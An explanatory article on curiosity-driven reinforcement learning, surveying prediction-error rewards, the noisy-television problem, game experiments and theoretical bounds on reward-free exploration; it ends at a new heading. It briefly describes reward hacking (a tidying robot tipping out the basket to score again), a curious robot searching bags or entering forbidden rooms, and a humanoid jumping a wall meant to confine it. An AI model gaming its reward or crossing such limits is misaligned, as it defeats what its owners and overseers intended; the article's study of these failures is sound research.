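# Learning a human's intended task from intrinsic motivation alone, and what human guidance adds

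## What it means to learn without external reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a high score. Engineers usually design the score for one task, such as giving one point for winning a game of backgammon and none for losing. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have left out the task score. Their programs learn instead from signals they compute themselves, such as the size of their prediction errors. Maximizing these signals leads the programs to explore and learn skills that no one specified. This leaves open whether such a program can learn the particular task a person has in mind, and how much it helps when people point, demonstrate, praise or choose between two attempts.

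### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state. For a robot arm, the state might be a camera image and the action a small change in the angle of each joint. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing that policy.

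The change depends on a number, the reward, that arrives after each action and may be zero most of the time. An agent that looked only to the next reward would never accept a small loss now for a large gain later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

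Here R with the subscript t+1 is the reward that follows the agent's action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 adds 1 to the return, and the same reward nine steps later adds about 0.39. The return isn't available in advance, so many agents learn to estimate it. The value of a state or an action is the return the agent expects from it. Value estimates allow an agent to credit an early backgammon move for a win much later in the game.

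This scheme does not specify where the reward comes from. Mathematically, the reward can be almost any function that turns states and actions into numbers.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is a number that comes from outside the agent and scores its behaviour on a task, while an intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience. Curiosity here means an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or learning. The terms come from psychology, where Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without being offered food. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of one student who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting and a classmate who does it for the grade.

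Many systems use both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to combine them, a weighted sum with weight λ on the intrinsic reward and 1 − λ on the extrinsic one. Learning without external reward is the case where λ equals 1, and the rest of the learning algorithm can stay the same.

However, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that a line between inside and outside cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) points out that the agent in the theory is only the part of an animal or robot that handles learning from reward, and that every reward signal arises inside the larger organism. When an animal eats, its brain produces the reward signal, which depends on hunger as well as on the food. In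 a robot, software has to turn a camera image or a button press into a number. Curiosity also depends on outside events, because something has to happen before it can be surprising.

An agent that learns without external reward still needs a reward signal. If the reward were zero at every step, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

Barto and his colleagues also reject the idea that intrinsic rewards are distinguished by being learned associations, so that exploring feels good because it led to food before. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form the association. Barto and his colleagues propose instead that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in degree. Singh, Lewis and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), where they treat the reward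 function as something that evolution might select. A computer search tried many reward functions, let a simulated agent learn from each one over a whole lifetime, and kept the function whose agents had the highest "fitness", meaning the amount of food eaten.

In one experiment, an agent lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, invisible until the agent stands on it. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate 1.1 worms on average. Its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. With no reward at all, the agent moved at random and ate 60.5. With the best reward function, it ate 408.7. That function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions that the agent had not tried recently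 in the same place.

Their other experiment shows that play can help an agent later. The agent's world had two boxes, which held no food for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). This difference led the agent to play with the boxes while they were empty, so it had learned where they were and how to open them by the time food appeared.

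Singh and colleagues infer that rewards for eating and rewards for exploring have the same origin and the same role. The rewards differ in how directly the behaviour leads to reproductive success. Eating contributes to it fairly reliably in a few steps, whereas play does so through a longer and less certain chain of effects. "Extrinsic" and "intrinsic" label regions of that continuum.

These worlds are tiny, so the results don't show how often an exploration reward would beat a task reward in a large one. But they do show that an agent said to have learned a task from curiosity alone may have had help from its reward, because an intrinsic reward can carry a good deal of information about a task if evolution or an engineer chose it with that task in mind. The winning reward in the worm world was mostly intrinsic in form, but a search had picked it by how many worms the agent ate. It also kept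 its term for eating, without which the agent would have eaten worms only as a by-product of exploring. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a milder hint. It learned skills in a simulated playroom from intrinsic reward, but they had hard-wired it to be interested in changes in light and sound, and the playroom contained a light switch, a bell and a music player.

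The continuum still has clear ends, and we can separate most cases by asking whether the reward would change if a particular person wanted a different outcome.

### Ability, knowledge and use

Suppose a household robot spends a month alone in a living room full of toys, with curiosity as its only reward. By the end it can roll a ball under the sofa, stack blocks, knock the stack over and drop blocks into a basket. These outcomes are its repertoire, the things it has learned to bring about whether or not anyone asked. The intended task is the one its owner wants done, which here is putting the toys in the basket before dinner.

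"Can the robot learn the task by itself?" now covers several questions:

- Can it acquire the ability? It has to get a block into the basket reliably, from wherever the block happens to lie.
- Does it know which ability is wanted? Its month of play contained both baskets and stacks, and the owner's preference for one of them was never part of the experience.
- Does it use the ability when asked? On hearing "tidy up", it has to go and do it, even if the gap behind the bookcase still offers more surprises.

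A robot may drop blocks into baskets perfectly without recognizing that a person wants this done, or it may understand the request but fail to place any blocks. To use an ability on request, the robot also needs a policy that can take the request as input. An ordinary policy chooses an action from the state alone, while a goal-conditioned policy also takes a description of the desired outcome.

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to test self-directed robots. In an intrinsic phase, the robot explores with no assigned task. In an extrinsic phase, it faces tasks drawn at random from everything a user might ask for in that environment, and its average performance measures how much it learned. Because the robot is given its goals in the extrinsic phase, a high average is good evidence that it is capable and useful, but no evidence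 that it could have worked out the goals for itself. The paper adds that the scheme works best in simplified laboratories, where there is little to learn and the robot's skills will probably match the later requests. In a real house, there is no obvious limit to what the robot could learn, and it may spend its time on skills no user will ask for.

A small amount of direction can change what a robot learns by exploring. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) gave a simulated robot arm a spoken purpose such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model picked out the relevant objects on the table. The robot was then rewarded equally for novelty, for keeping its gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and for lifting such an object by at least 5 centimetres. Two comparison systems explored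 without a purpose. The directed robot did clearly better on tests with the relevant cube, and it learned to pick the cube up and place it in a box, which the others had not begun to learn. It also improved at pushing the cube, although its reward did not include pushing. It did somewhat worse with the irrelevant cube. Most conditions had only three training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

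The speaker in this experiment never gave a numerical reward, but two of the three parts of the reward depended on what the speaker said. The purpose only partly identified the task. It narrowed the task from "anything on this table" to "something with the blue cube", and the experimenters still had to show the robot a picture of each goal at test time.

### What people can tell a learner

Guidance is any human input, such as a spoken purpose, other than a numerical reward. Different kinds of guidance give the learner different information.

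| Guidance | In the living room | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested action | The owner points at the basket, or says "try the basket" | What to try |
| Labelled goal | A photograph of the toys in the basket | What counts as the goal |
| Demonstration | The owner puts a few toys away while the robot watches | How to do it |
| Comparison | The owner watches two attempts and picks the better one | Which of two results is better |

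Each kind of guidance leaves something out. A suggestion gets the robot to the basket but gives no information about whether what happened there was good. The photograph doesn't show how to reach the goal, and it includes open curtains, which may or may not be part of that goal. Demonstrations are ambiguous because, as Yu and colleagues note, many different rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. The owner who put three toys away may have wanted a clear floor, a full basket, or those particular toys out of the dog's reach. If a person compares two failed attempts, the robot learns only which one was less bad.

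The survey by Yu's group lists three kinds of human input from which a program can learn a reward, namely demonstrations, goals and preferences (their word for comparisons). The list omits suggestions, which makes sense because a suggestion changes what the learner experiences next but contains no judgement of it.

Barto separates a critic, which only scores behaviour, from a teacher, who can say what the action should have been. A teacher who only says "Good!" is acting as a critic. Chentanez and colleagues treat a word of praise as a stimulus that something inside the organism has to convert into reward, so how to classify the word depends on what the robot does with it. If an engineer has programmed the robot to add 1 to its reward when it hears "Good!", the robot is learning from extrinsic reward. If the robot instead takes the word as evidence about what the person wants, to weigh along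 with a glance or a frown, then the word is a social cue, which is a gaze, gesture, word or expression from which an agent can learn something. Researchers who report learning "without reward" from people's reactions have to say which of these their software did.

### Why people do not simply write the reward down

For a simple task, designers can write the reward by hand. A standard simulated walking task, as Yu and colleagues describe it, rewards the agent for staying up and moving forward and penalizes effort. Outside the laboratory, rewards are often missing or hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for how tidy a living room is, for example. A slightly wrong reward can be worse than none. A robot that earns a point for every toy it drops into the basket can earn more by tipping the basket out and starting again than by stopping when the floor is clear. Researchers call this reward hacking,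 and it is a central worry in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

Replacing the written reward with curiosity avoids that mistake, but it also removes the agent's only information about what anyone wanted. Baldassarre and colleagues note that a robot guided only by intrinsic motivation might search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room. A curiosity reward includes no penalty for any of these, and it is likely to favor looking inside a stranger's bag because the contents are new to the robot.

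## What curiosity alone teaches an agent

One common form of curiosity rewards an agent for wrong predictions. The agent predicts what its next action will lead to, and the larger the error, the larger the reward. This pushes the agent toward things it can't yet predict, and it can learn skills as a result, such as clearing levels of a video game without ever receiving the score. It is harder to say how much of that skill comes from curiosity, because the game itself may contribute.

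### Turning prediction errors into a reward

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, described the version that many later studies use. Each step of the agent's life goes like this:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the current observation (a camera image, say) into a short list of numbers, its features.
2. The agent picks an action. A second network, the forward model, takes the features and the action and predicts the features of the next observation.
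3. The next observation arrives, and the encoder computes its actual features.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features as its reward.

Leaving out a scaling constant, the reward is

$$r_t = \lVert f(\phi(x_t), a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where x is an observation, a an action, φ the encoder and f the forward model. Suppose the household robot pushes a ball for the first time, and the encoder describes each image with just two numbers. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the actual features are (0.6, 0.2), so the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. A hundred pushes later the model predicts (0.58, 0.22) for the same push, and the reward has fallen to 0.0008.

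The reward shrinks because the forward model trains on everything the agent does, which reduces the error that the agent's policy tries to increase. Once the model has learned to predict the results of a behavior, that behavior stops producing reward, and the agent does better by trying something new. Because the agent maximizes the return and not only the next reward, it will also cross a familiar hallway to reach an unfamiliar room.

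### Which features to predict

The simplest choice is to skip the encoder and predict the image itself, pixel by pixel. Pathak and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

They sort what an agent sees into things it can control, things it can't control but that affect it (such as a car someone else is driving), and things that do neither, such as the leaves. Good features would cover the first two groups and leave out the third. They therefore train the encoder on inverse dynamics, which means predicting the agent's action between two successive observations from the features of both. A leaf's position doesn't help predict the action, so this training gives the encoder no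 incentive to represent it.

A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of features in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They argue that features should ideally be compact, contain everything important, and stay the same during training, since the reward changes whenever the features do. No option clearly has all three properties. Pixels contain everything and never change, but they aren't compact. Inverse-dynamics features are compact, but they keep changing as the encoder learns and may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect. An untrained encoder with random weights requires the least computation, and its features never change, but they may omit something important.

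Pixels did badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues compared them with other features. Random features did surprisingly well, which they take as a hint that popular test games are visually simpler than people assumed.

### Other ways to measure curiosity

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction can fail: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model is too limited or lacks necessary information, or training has failed to find the best model available. Only the first is a good reason to explore, because it means the agent has found something new.

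Random network distillation, the method in that paper, avoids the second and third problems by measuring how new a situation looks instead of trying to predict the consequences of actions. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the first network's output. The reward is the second network's error. Nothing in this task is random, because the same image always has the same correct answer, and the error is large mainly for images unlike those the agent has seen before.

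Three more measures are common in this research. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different things and spreads its time evenly among them. Information gain measures how much an experience improves the agent's knowledge of how its world works. A coin toss is always surprising, but after a few hundred tosses the agent learns almost nothing from another. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. If four buttons reliably produce four different results, the agent has two bits of empowerment, and if all four do the same thing, it has none.

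### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues ran the first large-scale test of agents trained on curiosity alone. They used 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended. The researchers looked at the score only afterwards, as a rough measure of what the agents had learned.

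Curiosity-driven agents using inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those using random features did so in 70%. For most of training, the figures were closer to 71% and 67%. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained with the score as their reward.

Breakout is one of the clearer successes. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the curious agent keeps hitting them. If it runs out of lives, the full wall comes back. The agent has seen that wall many times and can predict it well, so losing returns it to a less interesting state.

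In Super Mario Bros., an agent driven by curiosity and trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. With either kind of features, an agent that had explored the first level explored the second faster than one starting from scratch. On a third level, which had night colours instead of day colours, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features kept an advantage.

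The curious agent did badly in other games, and in a few it did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples of poor results. They suggest that the score may have little to do with what there is to explore, or that the agent may explore inefficiently. Pong illustrates the first explanation. The agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game emulator.

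Leaving out the end-of-episode signal matters because the signal gives an agent a reason to survive that has nothing to do with curiosity. Most reinforcement learning programs stop adding up the return when a game ends. The curiosity reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so under that rule each extra step alive can only add to the return, and death forfeits all future reward. In many games, survival is most of the task. Burda and colleagues note that an agent that earns 1 point for each step alive can get a high score in Breakout. Researchers who leave the signal in may credit curiosity with what the agent learned from the signal.

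To remove the hint, they continued the return past the end of each game, so that death just led to another situation. In the random network distillation experiments, this also helped agents trained without any score explore more of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked doors and deadly traps. One run reached 21 rooms, and the game's first level has 24. An agent whose return ends at death may avoid a dangerous jump even if an unseen room lies beyond it.

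### The television problem

An agent whose reward is prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows static, because the next frame is always unpredictable and the reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of it in their game experiments, so they deliberately created a case of it.

Burda and colleagues used a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the farthest room. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long enough training.

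Inverse-dynamics features should filter out irrelevant noise such as leaves moving in a breeze, but they may not filter out a television when the agent holds the remote control. A sudden change of picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so the encoder probably has to track the picture to identify the action.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much damage this can do. In one of their tests, an agent drives a simulated car in a valley. They added a control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Without this control, an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity visited 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and speed. With it, the agent visited 12.8%. Random network distillation fell from 45.5% to 28.0%, so a fixed target doesn't remove the problem entirely. One likely reason is that each burst of noise is a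 new input, even if the correct answer for it is fixed. (The agents in this test could also earn a few rewards at random places in the valley.)

Hou and colleagues reward improvement in place of error. Their agent has a second model that estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest round of training:

$$r_t = (\text{expected earlier error}) - (\text{current error})$$

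The difference between the two errors is about zero both for static, where the errors are equally large, and for anything the agent has already mastered, where they are both small. The agent earns a reward only for things it is currently learning to predict. The idea dates from 1991, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to implement it.

In the valley, the new method dropped only from 76.5% to 67.0% when noise was added. It was the best of seven methods with noise, though four of the others beat it without noise. Hou's team also tested exploration without external reward in three versions of a 3D maze with 2,176 places. One was quiet, one had a wall of flickering pixels, and in the third the agent could see a random photograph by standing idle. The method reached an average of 1,348 places across the three versions, 7.6% more than the next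 best. Noise is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2018, though reducing its effect makes exploration somewhat worse where there is none.

### Help from the game designer

Agents trained on curiosity alone, without access to the score, still often score points. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because of how games are designed. A good game keeps showing new things to players who make progress, so an agent that seeks novelty will often make progress too. On this view, the designer indirectly guides the agent by building a world in which it must do certain things to see something new.

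They offer this only as a possible explanation, but we can check it against other results. If it is right, an agent driven by curiosity should score well where it has to make progress to see new things, and poorly elsewhere.

Montezuma's Revenge suits curious agents because picking up a key earns points and lets the player open a door to new rooms. In the random network distillation experiments, agents without access to the score collected up to 6,700 points in a single game, but not consistently. Once an agent had picked up an object often enough, doing so was no longer new, and the agent had no reason to repeat it.

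Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. They trained agents on the same games using curiosity, the score, or both as the reward, and recorded the average score per step over all of training.

| Training signal | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
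| Random network distillation | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Score only | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity and score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
| Random network distillation and score | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, both agents trained on curiosity alone outscored the agent trained on the score. There is little to see in the game except what happens to the bricks, and hitting bricks is the task. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, fights off sharks and rescues divers. The sharks and divers appear at random from the sides of the screen, whether or not the player does anything useful, and curiosity alone did about as well as random actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on the score alone was useless because the agent almost never earned any points. The agent trained with random network distillation alone earned some, and adding the score to its reward multiplied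 its result by about 20.

The designer explanation predicts this pattern, but three games are a small sample, and they differ in other ways too. None of these studies ran a stronger test, which would rearrange one game so that progress no longer led anywhere new, while keeping its rules and scoring the same.

The explanation also limits what we can conclude from the Atari results about a robot at home. Burda and colleagues compare game designers to architects and gardeners, who also lay out spaces to guide people through them, so a house may contain some guidance of this kind. But nobody arranged the living room so that putting toys in the basket would reveal something new, and tipping them out is probably more surprising.

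### Curious agents and human players

Players may care about more than a game's score, since they also wander, experiment and look behind things. Matusch and colleagues therefore asked whether measures of curiosity match human play better than they match the score. For 26 combinations of agent and game, covering the three Atari games and a wood-chopping task in Minecraft, they calculated input entropy, information gain and empowerment over everything the agent had experienced. They then computed how each measure correlated with human play and with the score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship.

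| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

All three intrinsic objectives correlate more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Task reward correlated with human similarity at 0.67, well below input entropy. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for building agents that behave like human players.

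Their measure of human similarity is very crude, however. They shrank every frame of the game to a grey image of 8 by 8 pixels, with four possible brightness levels per pixel. Then they took the distinct images seen by the agent and by human players, and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. This leaves out what the players did, in what order, and why, so an agent that reached the same scenes by accident would get the same result as one that played like a person.

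The overlaps were also tiny, with a high of 3.5% in Breakout and none above 0.004% in Minecraft. One reason is that the agents produced 100 million frames per Atari game and the humans only about 250,000. The researchers also don't know what instructions the human players had, so some may have been chasing the score and others looking around.

Some of the correlations depend heavily on the choice of formula. With a different measure of the overlap between humans and agents, the correlation between human similarity and task reward fell from 0.67 to 0.26, while the correlation between human similarity and input entropy fell only to 0.77. For information gain, the team counted each kind of event once, reasoning that these games are nearly deterministic and a repeat teaches the agent nothing. When they counted every repeat, information gain's correlation with human similarity went from 0.79 to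 −0.36. The link between human play and seeing many different things therefore looks fairly solid, but the exact ranking of the three measures does not.

Even a solid correlation wouldn't show what happens if we train an agent to maximize one of these measures. The correlations describe agents that had mostly trained on something else, and an agent trained to maximize a measure may find ways to raise it that none of them used. In Minecraft, the agent that acted at random had the highest input entropy, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images. An agent trained to maximize input entropy could learn to swing the camera around without chopping any wood.

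*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) provides a better comparison with people. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the buttons, but nobody mentioned a goal or showed a score. The researchers counted "achievements" such as collecting a material or making a tool, some of which depend on earlier ones.

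Adults did better than the curiosity-driven agents on all five measures of exploration. The agents needed over 100 times as much experience to reach a similar level. An agent with a hand-written reward for achievements also beat the curiosity-driven agents on most measures, partly because most of the measures count achievements. The adults had an advantage too, because 54% of them had played Minecraft and knew that trees are good for making tools.

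People with higher input entropy and higher empowerment made more progress, which agrees with Matusch and colleagues. Information gain was not linked to progress. Lidayan's group suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. In a direct example of the gap between correlation and training, one of their agents had a reward designed to increase entropy but ended up with lower entropy than the other trained agents. The reward measured entropy in an abstract description of the game that the agent had learned, while the researchers measured entropy over objects, tools and health.

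The human players may also have had goals of their own, which the agents lacked. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often said what they were trying to do ("I need meat!") unlocked more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. Ten children are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that people without an assigned task set one for themselves.

### Rewarding unpredictable futures

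Most of the methods so far reward an agent based on whether the current or next observation is surprising. C-TeC, a recent method from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), rewards actions after which it is hard to predict where the agent will end up further in the future.

C-TeC has two encoders. One, φ, turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and the other, ψ, does the same for a state that comes later. During training, the encoders see pairs in which the later state really did follow, along with pairs matched at random. They learn to place the true pairs close together and the random ones far apart. The reward is the distance between an action and what actually came after it:

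$$r_t = \lVert \phi(s_t, a_t) - \psi(s_f) \rVert$$

Here the future state, written s with the subscript f, is one that the program samples from later in the same run, usually with a preference for the near future. If the encoders were perfect, the average reward would be

$$H(S_f \mid s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(s_f)]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up. The second is higher when those places are common in the agent's past experience. C-TeC therefore favors actions that could lead to many different places that the agent has visited before. As the agent's experience grows, the high-reward area moves outward. A maze map on the project's web page, *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Temporal Contrastive Learning*, shows that the reward is highest near the starting point after 3 million steps and far away later in training.

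Static on a television doesn't help the encoders tell which future belongs to which action, so they learn to ignore it. Mohamed and colleagues tested this on a 256-by-256 grid with a region of randomly changing colours, and the agent still covered the whole grid. However, the agent could visit this region but not switch it, unlike the television that fooled inverse-dynamics curiosity.

In three simulated robot tasks, C-TeC reached more states than inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation and an older method based on a forward model. A four-legged robot in a maze visited about 2,500 positions with C-TeC, compared with 849 with the forward-model method, and a robot arm moved a cube to about 135,000 positions, compared with 35,000. A competing method that rewards distance from past states did better on the arm task and about equally well in the four-legged robot's maze. These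 figures measure coverage, not success. The arm's official task is to move the cube from a blue bin to a particular spot in a red one, and an agent can move the cube to many positions without learning that this spot is the goal.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran C-TeC for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. C-TeC unlocked more achievements than three other curiosity methods, including inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation. This is better evidence than another Atari score because the world is open and different in every game, with no fixed levels. But the game's designers still made the agent's options grow as it progresses, since wood lets it build a table and a table lets it make tools.

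The researchers also made choices that helped C-TeC. They used the distance measure that worked best in each setting, one for the robots and another for Craftax. In Craftax, they also discounted the future so steeply that little beyond the next step or two counted, which means looking far ahead contributed little to this result. In some of the robot runs, they told the program which part of the future to consider, such as the position of the cube. That resembles the spoken purpose in Cartoni's experiment, since someone has told the agent which object is important. C-TeC also did better than the older methods when it was not given this hint.

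*A Single Goal Is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025) reports that contrastive learning, which separates true pairs from random ones, can also train an agent to reach a particular goal that a person shows it. C-TeC has no such goal, and it can settle on behaviour that nobody would ask for. In a small branching maze where one junction was hard to leave, the agent learned to stay at the junction because several different futures were still possible from there.

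A simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze learned to jump over the wall and get out, which none of the other methods discovered. The usual task in this maze is to reach a given spot. The jump might delight someone who only wants the humanoid to get there quickly, but it would not please someone who put up the wall to keep the humanoid in.

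## Why exploration cannot reveal which task is wanted

Suppose Ada and Ben buy the same model of household robot and put it in identical living rooms with identical toys. Ada wants the toys in the basket, and Ben wants them on the windowsill. Both go away for a month without saying, showing or labelling anything, leaving the robots to explore out of curiosity.

What a robot does at the end of that month depends on its program, the room, and chance events such as how a ball bounces. The program and the room are the same in both homes, and the chance events have the same probabilities, so both robots are equally likely to behave in any given way. If Ada's robot is 80% likely to fill her basket, Ben's is 80% likely to fill his, which leaves at most a 20% chance that Ben gets what he wants. Averaged over the two owners, the chance of success can't exceed 50%.

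The same reasoning covers any number of tasks. Suppose there are k tasks, no two of which the robot can do at once, and an owner is equally likely to want any of them. If p with the subscript i is the probability that the robot ends up doing task i, its chance of doing the one its owner wants is

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k}{k} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

because the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another add up to at most 1.

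Suppose there are four equally likely tasks: putting the toys in the basket, on the windowsill, in a tower on the rug, or in a circle on the rug. The robot's chance of doing the one its owner wants is at most 25%, whether it always fills the basket or picks a task at random. Identifying one of k equally likely tasks takes log₂ k bits, which here means two yes-or-no answers. If the owner answers "Do they belong on the rug?", two tasks remain and the best possible chance rises to 50%. A second answer then identifies the task.

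The 25% limit doesn't depend on how intelligent the robot is. A better curiosity reward or another year of exploration might teach it to do all four tasks perfectly, but the limit would be the same.

The argument depends on the owners giving no sign of what they want. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines reward-free exploration as choosing actions without regard to the task reward. The argument requires more than that, because information about the task can reach the robots in other ways. If Ada had left half the toys in the basket, or if an engineer had chosen the curiosity reward with baskets in mind, the two robots could behave differently for a reason connected to what their owners want.

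The tasks also have to be incompatible. If Ada only wanted the toys in the basket and Ben only wanted the lamp off, a robot could do both and satisfy them both. But people usually care about side effects too. If Ada is reading by the lamp, for example, the robot can't turn it off for Ben without disturbing her.

### Learning everything first and hearing the task later

Two bits is very little information, and even choosing among a million equally likely tasks takes only about 20 bits, less than a short typed word. So perhaps the robot should learn to do everything, and its owner can tell it the task afterwards. The owner would still choose the task, but would have to do very little. Whether this is practical depends on how much exploration the robot needs to learn everything.

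Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for worlds with a finite number of states. The agent first explores without any reward. Then it has to stop exploring, someone gives it a reward function, and it has to compute a good policy from the data it already has. Their method works as follows:

1. For each state and time step, the program invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm finds policies that earn this reward.
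2. The agent repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it for an episode, and records what happens.
3. The program counts how often each action led from one state to another, which gives it an estimated model of the world.
4. When someone supplies a reward function, the program plans in this model.

Some states are almost impossible to reach under any policy. The method can ignore them, because no policy could collect much reward there anyway.

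With high probability, the agent can compute a policy for each of any number of reward functions, with expected total reward within ε of the best possible, even if an adversary chooses the functions after exploration ends. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the method needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method with this guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes.

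Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed the gap between the two bounds for worlds whose rules can change from one time step to the next. They raised the lower bound to H³S²A/ε², which matches the best method already known. Their comparison of results also shows how much it matters when the agent hears about the task:

| What the agent knows before it explores | Episodes needed, for small ε |
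|---|---|
| The reward function | H³SA/ε² |
| A limited list of candidate reward functions | H³SA/ε² |
| Nothing about the reward | H³S²A/ε² |

Not knowing the reward in advance multiplies the amount of exploration needed by S, the number of states. An agent that knows the reward only has to estimate how good each action's consequences are on average, while one that must be ready for any reward has to learn the probability of each of up to S possible next states.

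An agent with a list of candidate tasks can avoid most of this exploration, even if it doesn't know which one it will face. The list can be fairly long. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method whose required exploration grows with log N for N candidates, so going from ten candidates to a thousand only triples that factor. An owner who says "it will be something to do with tidying" before leaving could save the robot a lot of exploration.

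These bounds are discouraging for large worlds. A room with three toys, each in one of ten places, has 1,000 states. With twelve toys it has 10¹² states, so S² is 10²⁴. At one episode per second, that many episodes would take about two million times the age of the universe. Naming the task in advance wouldn't make learning practical, because even S episodes would take over 30,000 years.

However, the bounds are for the worst case, and real rooms have structure. Moving a ball usually works the same way wherever the teddy bear is. Theorists often express structure by assuming that d features describe each state and action well enough for both the world's rules and the reward to be linear in them. The bound then doesn't depend on the number of states. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports a bound of about d³H⁶/ε² for one such method. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware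 RL* (2022) shows that, in worlds of this kind, receiving the reward only after exploring doesn't make learning harder. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats exploration in these worlds as upfront effort shared across all later rewards.

But these theories require someone to supply the features, and the guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. If the features include the teddy bear's position but not its orientation, the robot can't prepare for an owner who wants the bear sitting upright.

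### Discovering skills without a reward

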